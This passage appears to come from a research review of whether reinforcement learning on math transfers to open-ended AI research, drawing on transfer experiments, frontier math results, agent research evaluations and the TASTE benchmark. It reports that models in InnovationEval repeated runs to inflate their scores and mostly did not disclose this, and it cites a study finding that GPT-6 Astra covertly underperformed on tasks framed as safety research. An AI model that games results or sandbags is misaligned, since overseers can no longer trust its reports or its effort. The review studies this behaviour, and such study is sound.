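Cheng and colleagues checked whether RL narrows the choice of strategies. For each of 240 questions in math, science and programming, they collected 16 responses from Qwen3-14B-Base and 16 from its math-trained version, then used a language model to group the responses by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the decrease. On one programming problem, 8 of the base model's 16 responses used binary search on a sorted list,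 compared with all 16 after math RL.

In addition, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. This is weak evidence that RL created new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time. A second batch of base responses would show how many "new" strategies appear by chance, but the analysis doesn't include one.

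The researchers also gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem.

| Benchmark (scores in %) | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, math RL | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, math RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
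| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

Pass@1 rose on all six benchmarks, while pass@1024 rose on three and fell on three. Both AIME changes are too small to support a conclusion. The drop on AIME 2024 comes from two questions. The base model had answered one of them correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two questions. The base model's perfect score on GPQA-Diamond means little, because the questions are multiple-choice and a model that guessed would eventually get every one right.

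BoxNet, where the model plans how to move colored boxes to their targets, gives stronger evidence of wider coverage. Before math RL, Gemma solved 16 of the 100 tasks at least once. Afterwards it solved those 16 plus 14 others, although its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one of the 14, it went from no successes to 749 in 1,024 attempts. In the pair of responses that Cheng and colleagues compared, the original model's plan delivered one of three boxes and the trained model's plan delivered all three.

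Reweighting could still explain this. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@1024 rises from about 10% to 87%. Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage depends mostly on problems like these, with success rates near 1/N. Coverage widens when RL makes rare successes more common and narrows when RL makes them rarer. Gemma may also have learned to plan more thoroughly, and counts of solved problems can't distinguish between the two explanations.

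RL can also suppress a good method, as it did when 5,000 coding problems were added to the training. One CodeContests problem is to sum all pairwise differences among up to 100,000 numbers, which a program must do efficiently to finish in time. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its correct programs sorted the numbers first. After the mixed training, every program ran out of time. The coding reward was the share of tests passed, so slow programs may have earned partial credit during training by passing the smaller tests.

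### Puzzles that help with math

Some studies test these theories more directly by controlling what the model learns and examining how its reasoning changes. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to math instead of the usual transfer from it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on four kinds of logic puzzle, with no math problems, and tested it on hard competition math.

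The model first imitated correct puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek model and then trained with RL. Its pass@32 on the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard rose from 16% to 23% after imitation and to 29% after RL. The starting model already had a lot of mathematical knowledge, so the puzzles probably improved its searching and checking rather than adding to that knowledge.

To see what had changed, the researchers classified short spans of each response by their purpose:

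| Average number per response on OlymMATH-Hard | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Checking | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Proposing a hypothesis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Backtracking | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Before the imitation stage, the model almost never proposed hypotheses or backtracked, so it learned both from the teacher. RL then produced longer runs of computing and checking but suppressed most of the exploration. The researchers suggest that once a model can usually recognize the right approach to a puzzle, searching for alternatives no longer improves its reward.

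They then added a bonus for correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before RL. The model's use of hypotheses and backtracking recovered toward earlier levels, and pass@32 reached 36%. The steps of 6 and 7 points are only a few problems each, so the separate effects of RL and the bonus are uncertain. The overall gain of 20 points is much harder to attribute to chance. The results support the idea that RL can crowd out useful strategies and suggest that a different reward can preserve them.

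### Causal reasoning and the need for initial competence

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, asked Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to calculate probabilities in networks of ten variables. Some questions were about one variable given an observed value of another. Others were about the effect of setting a variable to a certain value. Counterfactual questions were about what would have happened if a variable had been different, given the values actually observed.

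When trained on one type of question and tested on the others, the 7B and 32B models did better with RL than with SFT. The comparison favors RL because the SFT models learned to answer directly, without writing any reasoning. When trained and tested on the same type, these models still did better with RL on the first two types, but not on counterfactuals.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference. Finding the probability of one variable requires summing over the possible values of others. After RL, the larger models more often removed variables one or two at a time instead of writing a single huge sum. They also made fewer mistakes in their derivations and calculations. Before RL, the 3B model tried to work step by step but rarely succeeded. Afterwards, it often gave an answer with no calculation.

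A standard way to answer the counterfactual questions is to build a second copy of the network. No model tried this before or after RL in the responses that Lu and colleagues read, and describing the method in the prompt hardly changed accuracy. RL therefore improved methods that already worked some of the time but did not add this missing one. The models also made fewer calculation errors, so they got better at carrying out a strategy as well as choosing one. This suggests that Cheng and colleagues' theory leaves out something important.

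### Teaching a model something new

Sun and colleagues tested whether RL can teach a procedure that the base model doesn't have. They invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game, so the model could not have learned it from existing code. In one family of puzzles, the program must check whether a sequence of colors contains a given pattern. Qwen3-4B failed all 12,800 attempts (128 on each of the 100 test puzzles), so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%.

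Ordinary pass-or-fail training made no progress because every attempt failed, so the researchers first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This stopped helping within about 100 steps, when the model still solved almost nothing but had begun to produce a few complete solutions. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

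This is the strongest evidence here that RL can do more than make existing solutions reliable. The base model failed 12,800 times, so it couldn't solve the puzzles in any practical sense, though someone could still argue that the trained model combined skills the base model already had. But the same kind of partial credit failed on a harder family of puzzles.

Practice on related puzzles also worked, but only when they required similar reasoning. Training on another family of puzzles about recognizing patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, but training on puzzles about comparing numbers did not, even though they had the same format and were about as difficult.

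In a second experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL, it solved 70% to 85% of new problems at the training difficulty, 50% to 75% at the next level and under 10% at the hardest. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two skills it had practiced separately, compared with almost none before training. But it still solved almost no problems that were qualitatively different, such as those involving motion that repeats perfectly.

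### Predictions for research tasks

None of these experiments tests open-ended research, but each account leads to a different expectation.

If RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, math RL should help with research steps that a model already gets right some of the time, such as checking a derivation. The base model's advantage over the RL-trained model when both get hundreds of attempts would matter less in research than in math, because no program can pick out the one good research plan among 256. But if an expert could recognize an unusual and valuable idea, training that made such ideas rarer would be a loss.

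Cheng and colleagues theorize that transfer depends on which strategies math problems reward. A contest problem has a definite answer and supplies the information needed to find it, so a model gains nothing by collecting more data or questioning whether the problem is worth solving. If research judgment depends on such strategies, math RL could weaken it while improving the calculations in the same project. Researchers could test this by counting the distinct approaches in a model's research proposals before and after math RL, and asking experts whether the good ones still appear afterward.

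The random-reward results suggest that math may have no special role. If so, other kinds of RL should help with research about as much as RL on math.

Sun and colleagues are more optimistic about science, if the feedback is detailed enough. They expect rubrics, step-by-step checkers and simulations to help models learn scientific tasks, as partial credit helped them learn the puzzles. On that view, models would gain new research skills from graded practice on research tasks, and math RL would help only where math and research require similar reasoning. The bouncing-ball results suggest that even such practice would prepare a model better for harder or combined versions of familiar tasks than for new kinds of problem.

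Lu and colleagues found that RL helped only where a model was already fairly competent, which is a reason to expect more transfer in frontier models than in the small models used in most transfer studies. But even their 32B model never used the standard method for counterfactuals, so a larger model may still lack the strategy that a research task needs.

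## Frontier models in mathematics and in open-ended AI research

Frontier models, the strongest models at a given time, are far larger than the ones in most transfer experiments, and people already use them for research. In the second half of 2026, frontier models solved dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics. In tests published over the same months, AI agents failed to write an acceptable paper on either of two open-ended questions in AI research, or to invent a training method as good as a recent one designed by people. Being good at mathematics doesn't seem to make a model good at research automatically. But the mathematics and the research tests mostly involved different models, and the two main research tests covered only three questions.

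### Why observation can't identify the cause

Developers train frontier models on many domains at once, as Nvidia did with Nemotron 3 Super. If a developer's next model is better at both mathematics and coding, the cause may be math RL, RL on code, a larger base model, better pretraining text or a better agent harness. No developer appears to have published a comparison between a frontier model and a copy trained without the math problems.

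Comparing many models doesn't solve the problem. If a developer doubles its spending on every kind of training with each new model, the models' scores in math, coding and research will probably rise together, even if training in each domain helps only that domain.

We learn more when one ability rises and another doesn't. A model that can prove hard theorems has presumably gained whatever general benefits math training offers. If it still does poor research, those benefits weren't enough to make it good at research, though they may have helped, since the model might have done even worse without them.

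### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard math problems whose answers a program can check. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that models reached 94% on it by September 2026, when he had predicted 32% by the end of the year. FrontierMath grades final answers, as math RL usually does, so it tests how far that kind of training can go in mathematics but provides little evidence about transfer to coding or research.

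On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 have full solutions and another 27% have solutions for special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result on about 9% of them and a full solution on about 6%. For 42% of the 372, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For these problems, a person only has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

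One of the results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but had ruled out only a thin, narrowing slice at the edges of that range. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and the theorem's statement in Lean takes nine lines. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models on November 20.

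By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples, which are often easy to check once found, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's release.

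Some of the proofs use known methods where nobody had thought to try them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considers completely unrelated both use a trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. He called both solutions "deeply creative". Another paper settles Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The obstacle had been that nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain kind of formula, and the model's proof does not use such a definition.

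However, OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and mathematicians had already judged many of them important. The results show that a model can solve problems in unexpected ways, which is a large part of research, but not whether it could have chosen the problems itself.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in theoretical computer science about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form. The hypothesis was that, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every formula with n variables in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer had checked the proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for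 3-SAT* (2026), using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found with no human input. The exponent of the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n, so on large enough formulas it takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps, however small δ is.

This result is further from contest mathematics than anything in the transfer experiments, and it overturned an assumption many researchers had relied on. It is still a theorem, so a proof checker could have confirmed every step. It shows that the models' abilities extend to another subject, but not to work no program can check.

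### General-purpose and specialized systems

These results would have little bearing on transfer if a system built only for mathematics had produced them. AlphaProof, which competed at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, was such a system. Google DeepMind trained it specifically to write proofs in Lean.

The recent results seem to have come from more general models. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model family, produced both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an "internal frontier model", which fits a general-purpose model but doesn't rule out extra training on mathematics. FrontierMath is a standard test for general-purpose language models, so its top scores probably came from such models too.

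OpenAI's method was also fairly ordinary. Dent (2026) reports in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro users get, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI produced the zeta function result by some other procedure.

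A general-purpose model may have been trained heavily on math, including proofs. Its developer may have rewarded proofs that pass a check by Lean or another model. If so, success on open problems would extend the training task rather than show transfer from training on short-answer problems.

### Two open questions in AI research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. They call this design a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

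The research questions came from two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first, "Personas", was about how the characters that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The second, "TabPFN", asked for a way to detect when a model for tables is given data that differs from what it was prepared for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, an agent harness that works with models from different developers. It had $3,000 for its own model calls, separate credit for GPUs and full access to the web.

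| Authors' ratings | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the 11 coauthors who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

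The agents went wrong when they met the first setbacks to those hypotheses. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, following one quick test with some positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours based on small experiments, and stuck with a negative result for the remaining 100-plus hours. It argued that no detector of the kind it sought could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

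The agent's own reviewer had made a similar objection. Each agent could send its draft to a second agent, which saw only the finished PDF and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started over, although both could have launched fresh copies of themselves that knew nothing about the failed approach.

Toner expects the habit of backtracking to help almost anywhere. These agents did backtrack in small ways, such as rerunning an experiment after criticism, but they did not abandon whole projects that were failing. Math problems give a model little practice at abandoning projects, because starting over takes only some more tokens and never means discarding days of work.

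Other failures had less to do with reasoning. Both agents exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected their papers without review. They ignored rules about how long to explore. Each left more than half of its $3,000 unspent, and one declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol found a real dataset in which the data shifted, while Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small tests of different ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. Like Opus, it failed to make a novel contribution.

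### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. An agent had to develop a new way of training a language model that beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared the agent's gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

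On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and the share fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. Sol seems to have achieved even that gain by copying earlier methods it had access to. Epoch put Fable 5's share at 2%, and Owen and Bye describe its technique as a failure.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a good score by chance, and they noted in their records that this would inflate the result. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

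In the TabPFN test, by contrast, Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in the Opus runs either. Two tests of Sol are weak evidence, but one obvious difference between them is that Epoch gave Sol a score to beat. If a score can serve as a reward, an agent can also exploit it, as models exploited rubrics in the experiments on open-ended writing.

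In InnovationEval, both models failed even though Epoch could measure whether a training method worked, so models do not always do well when a program can check the result. Each check took a lot of resources, and the measurements were noisy. Proofs avoid both problems because a model can examine each step as it writes, and a valid proof stays valid. The precision of feedback and the resources it takes may matter as much as whether an automatic check exists.

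### Newer models

Epoch also tested two models that had probably learned about SDPO during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither model matched the human result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the original paper.

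A shortage of ideas therefore doesn't fully explain the earlier failures. Fable 5.1 had a good idea and dropped it after discouraging results, much as the TabPFN agent dropped its own hypotheses. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck. This is compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that their agents could do all the engineering, because an agent can do the engineering and still fail to get a promising method to work.

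The results for GPT-6 Astra also show how quickly such tests become outdated. Once a model has learned from a paper, a test based on it measures memory as well as inventiveness. The same can happen to *ResearchGym* (2026), which takes research tasks from published papers and grades agents by running what they produce.

Tests in late 2026 found similar limits. FrontierML, a benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, has 25 machine learning research challenges. For each, an agent gets 12 hours and powerful GPUs, and can design its own experiments and measures of success. All five models in the first test missed the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models in the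 title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

A single model can also be strong in some fields and weak in others. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 professional domains, but call it bad at software engineering. With an average of about 19 tasks per domain, the standard error of one domain's score could be over 10 percentage points if graders pass or fail each task. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that a model with one strong result is strong everywhere. The reported weakness is also in a field where training on repositories has produced clear gains.

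### The case for a growing gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results, and so measure performance on the kind of task where progress has been fastest. All three also worked on the shadow evaluations.

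Their best evidence comes from comparing that study with the same group's earlier work, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app on its own in a similar OpenClaw setup. Agents have also become much better at reproducing published research. The harness and the length of the project are unlikely to explain why Opus 4.8 failed on the research questions, since the weaker Opus 4.6 completed a long engineering project under similar conditions.

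The position also has a plausible mechanism, since it is hard to grade the choice of a hypothesis or the decision to abandon a project. If skills from checkable tasks transferred easily, a model that could solve famous open problems should at least not treat a test on a few hand-picked examples as conclusive.

But the evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence that it's growing. To show growth, researchers would need to repeat the same open-ended test on successive models, and the shadow evaluations are the first of their kind from this group. Their limited evidence about change is mildly positive. Opus 4.8 wrote much better papers with extended reasoning than without it, and Sol used more realistic data than Opus. Owen and Bye likewise judge that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. Models may be improving at open-ended research too,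 but more slowly or from a lower starting point.

It's also uncertain whether open-endedness is the underlying difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch experiment in which three frontier models failed to improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned. Board games have clear outcomes, so the weakness looks more like trouble learning from experience during a long task. That would hurt research as well, and a program could, in principle, reward such learning.

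### The laboratories' case

Researchers at AI companies have argued that their training isn't confined to easily checked answers. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander Wei, who led the work, attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing at test time, rather than a task-specific method. He also pointed out that Olympiad proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify, so progress had required going beyond rewards based on clear-cut checks.

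Later events have strengthened this argument. Sixteen months after that announcement, AI had moved from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis. A long proof requires many decisions that don't appear in the final answer, such as which lemma to try and when to give up on an approach. General-purpose models now make those decisions well enough to surprise specialists in both mathematics and computer science.

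The companies also report that AI now does much of their own research. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction. A company's researchers see its models work on thousands of real projects, while outside evaluators have studied only a handful.

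These reports describe less than full automation. A percentage of decisions counts all decisions equally, but if people make five of a project's 100 decisions, those five may include which question to study and whether to believe the answer. The success of training a smaller model is also fairly easy to measure, because its developers can test the model on benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to the trade magazine R&D World, the evaluation group METR concluded that Sol doesn't make fully automated AI research possible.

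A bigger problem for the question of transfer is that Wei's statement implies that the same training method can work in many domains, but not that training on mathematics improves performance in the others. A developer could apply one method to math, code and scientific reports, and get a model that is good at all three only because it practiced all three. The laboratories' progress is strong evidence that RL can work on tasks that require more than short answers, but weak evidence that RL on mathematics is the cause.

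Frontier models may get better at research without any transfer from mathematics. If a model could reliably judge the quality of a research paper, developers could use its judgments as a reward. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations raised many of the same objections as the human experts, which is encouraging. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognized poor work or would have rejected any paper. Tests of how well models judge research ideas provide more direct evidence of their judgment.

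### How far the two sets of results are comparable

The mathematics and the research tests differ in almost everything that could affect a success rate.

| Test | Models | Questions | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's math release | Internal OpenAI model | About 4,000 | Lean for 42% of the results |
| Shadow evaluations | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | Original authors for Opus, the study team for Sol |
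| InnovationEval, main test | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | 1 | Measured gain in training |

The number of attempts matters most. OpenAI's model produced nothing publishable on roughly 3,600 problems, but those failures did no harm because the successes were easy to recognize. The shadow evaluations had three full runs. If agents succeeded at open research questions about 9% of the time, the rate at which the model produced results in mathematics, three independent runs would all fail about 75% of the time. The low marks are more informative than the number of failures, since neither paper came close to acceptance. Still, a laboratory that ran 4,000 such projects might get some good papers, though it would then have to find them among the rest.

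Timing also favors mathematics, since GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and the mathematical results that drew the most attention date from October and November. No published test has given the internal models behind those results an open-ended AI research question. The late-2026 tests of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are closer in date to the mathematical results, but they cover office and professional work more than original research.

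The judges of the research tests may have been too harsh. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen a different approach to the same question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they released their logs so that others could check their interpretation. The bug in OpenClaw also wiped the agent's working memory 14 times in one run and five times in the other, although the two papers were about equally poor.

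Some low scores may not reflect a lack of ability. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, which could explain part of its 2% score on Epoch's test. A model may also hold back on its own. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) found this in GPT-6 Astra, which completed about 10% of the graded items when matched coding tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

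## Tests of judgment about research ideas

The agents in the shadow evaluations did competent engineering but misjudged which approaches were worth pursuing. Choosing what to work on is a different skill from solving a given problem. Nobody can check these choices quickly, partly because rejected projects never produce results. Reinforcement learning on math doesn't directly train a model to make these choices, so an improvement here would be unusually strong evidence of transfer.

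Researchers test models' judgment by asking them to compare research ideas. On TASTE, the most direct of these tests, 19 frontier models averaged 52%. Guessing would score 50%, and experienced researchers an estimated 77%. Training on citation counts made small models much better at predicting which of two papers would receive more citations, so at least one kind of judgment improves with training on data specific to it. But a general-purpose frontier model predicted citations about as well as the trained small models.

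### The TASTE benchmark

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher preferred. They built the test in four steps.

1. They collected 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, which runs four-month projects. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated each proposal. The team added some questions and kept 45.
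2. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and further rounds of mostly automated selection left three per question, or 135 in all.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. Four people covered each question. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
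4. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After a cap of ten appearances per proposal, 92 pairs remained.

That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared the preference with scores from the two people who had rated the same question in the other discussion pair. The scores agreed with the preference 77% of the time.

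The team gave the models each pair in both orders, with and without the motivating questions, and averaged the results. The table shows nine of the 19 models.

| Model (scores in %) | Released | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60 | 69 | 31 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59 | 66 | 33 | 53 |
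| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 58 | 57 | 28 | 50 |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56 | 60 | 67 | 50 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 55 | 59 | 33 | 44 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51 | 52 | 22 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48 | 49 | 28 | 50 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 45 | 51 | 31 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41 | 47 | 22 | 56 |
| Average of all 19 | | 52 | 54 | 33 | 47 |

### How close the scores are to guessing

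For a model that guesses on 92 pairs, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. All 19 models scored in that range, with Fable 5 at its upper edge. Its 60% means about 55 correct answers, nine more than guessing would produce on average. A single guesser would do that well about 4% of the time, but among 19 independent guessers the odds that at least one would are about even. The spread of the scores also looks like chance. Their standard deviation is 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would give.

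The evidence that more reasoning helps is slightly stronger for Fable 5. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. No other model clearly improved in both settings. But a 12-point gain is a difference of only 11 pairs, and both settings use the same proposals, so the two gains are not independent evidence.

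The ranking of the models depends on the prompt. In the main test, each model predicted a particular researcher's verdict. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Haiku 4.5, a small model and the oldest in the group, also reached 62%. Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier ratings raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% and lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. With this many combinations of model and prompt, a few will score well by chance.

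The evidence for a gap between models and experts is stronger. Fable 5 scores 17 points below the human estimate, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference.

### What sways the models

Many models changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places. The swap changed the stated probability by an average of about 4 percentage points for Fable 5 and up to 25 for other models. Averaging over both orders removes the direct effect of order, but models with larger changes still tended to score lower. When a model has no firm view of which proposal is better, its answer probably depends mostly on their order.

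The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed to ignore this. When both proposals addressed the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on fit to the question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs averaged 33%, well below chance. Hiding the question raised it to 47%, still no better than guessing. The human estimate for these pairs is 82%. Removing this bias would therefore add at most about 3 points to the average model's overall score.

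Math RL could plausibly encourage the habit, since it rewards answering the question as posed. Instruction-following training could too, and the benchmark can't separate their effects.

In another test, the models compared the proposals separately on importance, tractability and novelty. For the five models that Baig and colleagues examined most closely, judgments of novelty correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. Judgments of importance correlated with the models' preferences but hardly with the researchers'. The models could apparently tell which proposal was more novel, and the researchers tended to prefer that one, but novelty had little influence on the models' choices. If so, part of the models' problem is that they don't know how much weight to give each quality, and more reasoning about the proposals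 wouldn't necessarily fix that.

### How good the human answers are

Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of other raters 53% of the time, no better than the models' did. Agreement rose to 68% among strongly confident raters who had discussed the proposals, and to about 80% when the scores also had to differ by two points. Discussion itself seems to have helped, because averaging the two partners' original scores produced only 57% agreement. But even after discussion, agreement stayed close to chance for preferences held with weak or medium confidence, which made up over four-fifths of the comparisons. So for most pairs of proposals, the experts have no shared answer that a model could learn.

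Of 129 disagreements, 23% came from different expectations about how an experiment would turn out, 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 17% from one researcher misreading the proposal in haste.

The labels also come from few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers and another supplied 27, so the test mostly measures agreement with two people's taste, although other raters usually agree with them. Ten raters from two organizations may not represent the views of AI safety researchers, let alone researchers in other fields. Safety research offers few outcomes to check these opinions against, and a model would lose a point for recognizing a good project that the researchers had underrated.

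In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models could not. One of the benchmark's authors conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had used few tokens and had no web search. Both the researchers and the model might do better with more time.

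All the proposals came from one model, and the selection steps favored those that resembled human work. The researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3 in 72% of cases, so the test covers a narrow band of quality. A researcher choosing among real projects would see more variety, which could make the choice easier. In an informal trial with a different setup, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals, which they judged the best of 40, in a real selection round at the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One came 37th of 74 and the other last.

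### Nine months without a clear gain

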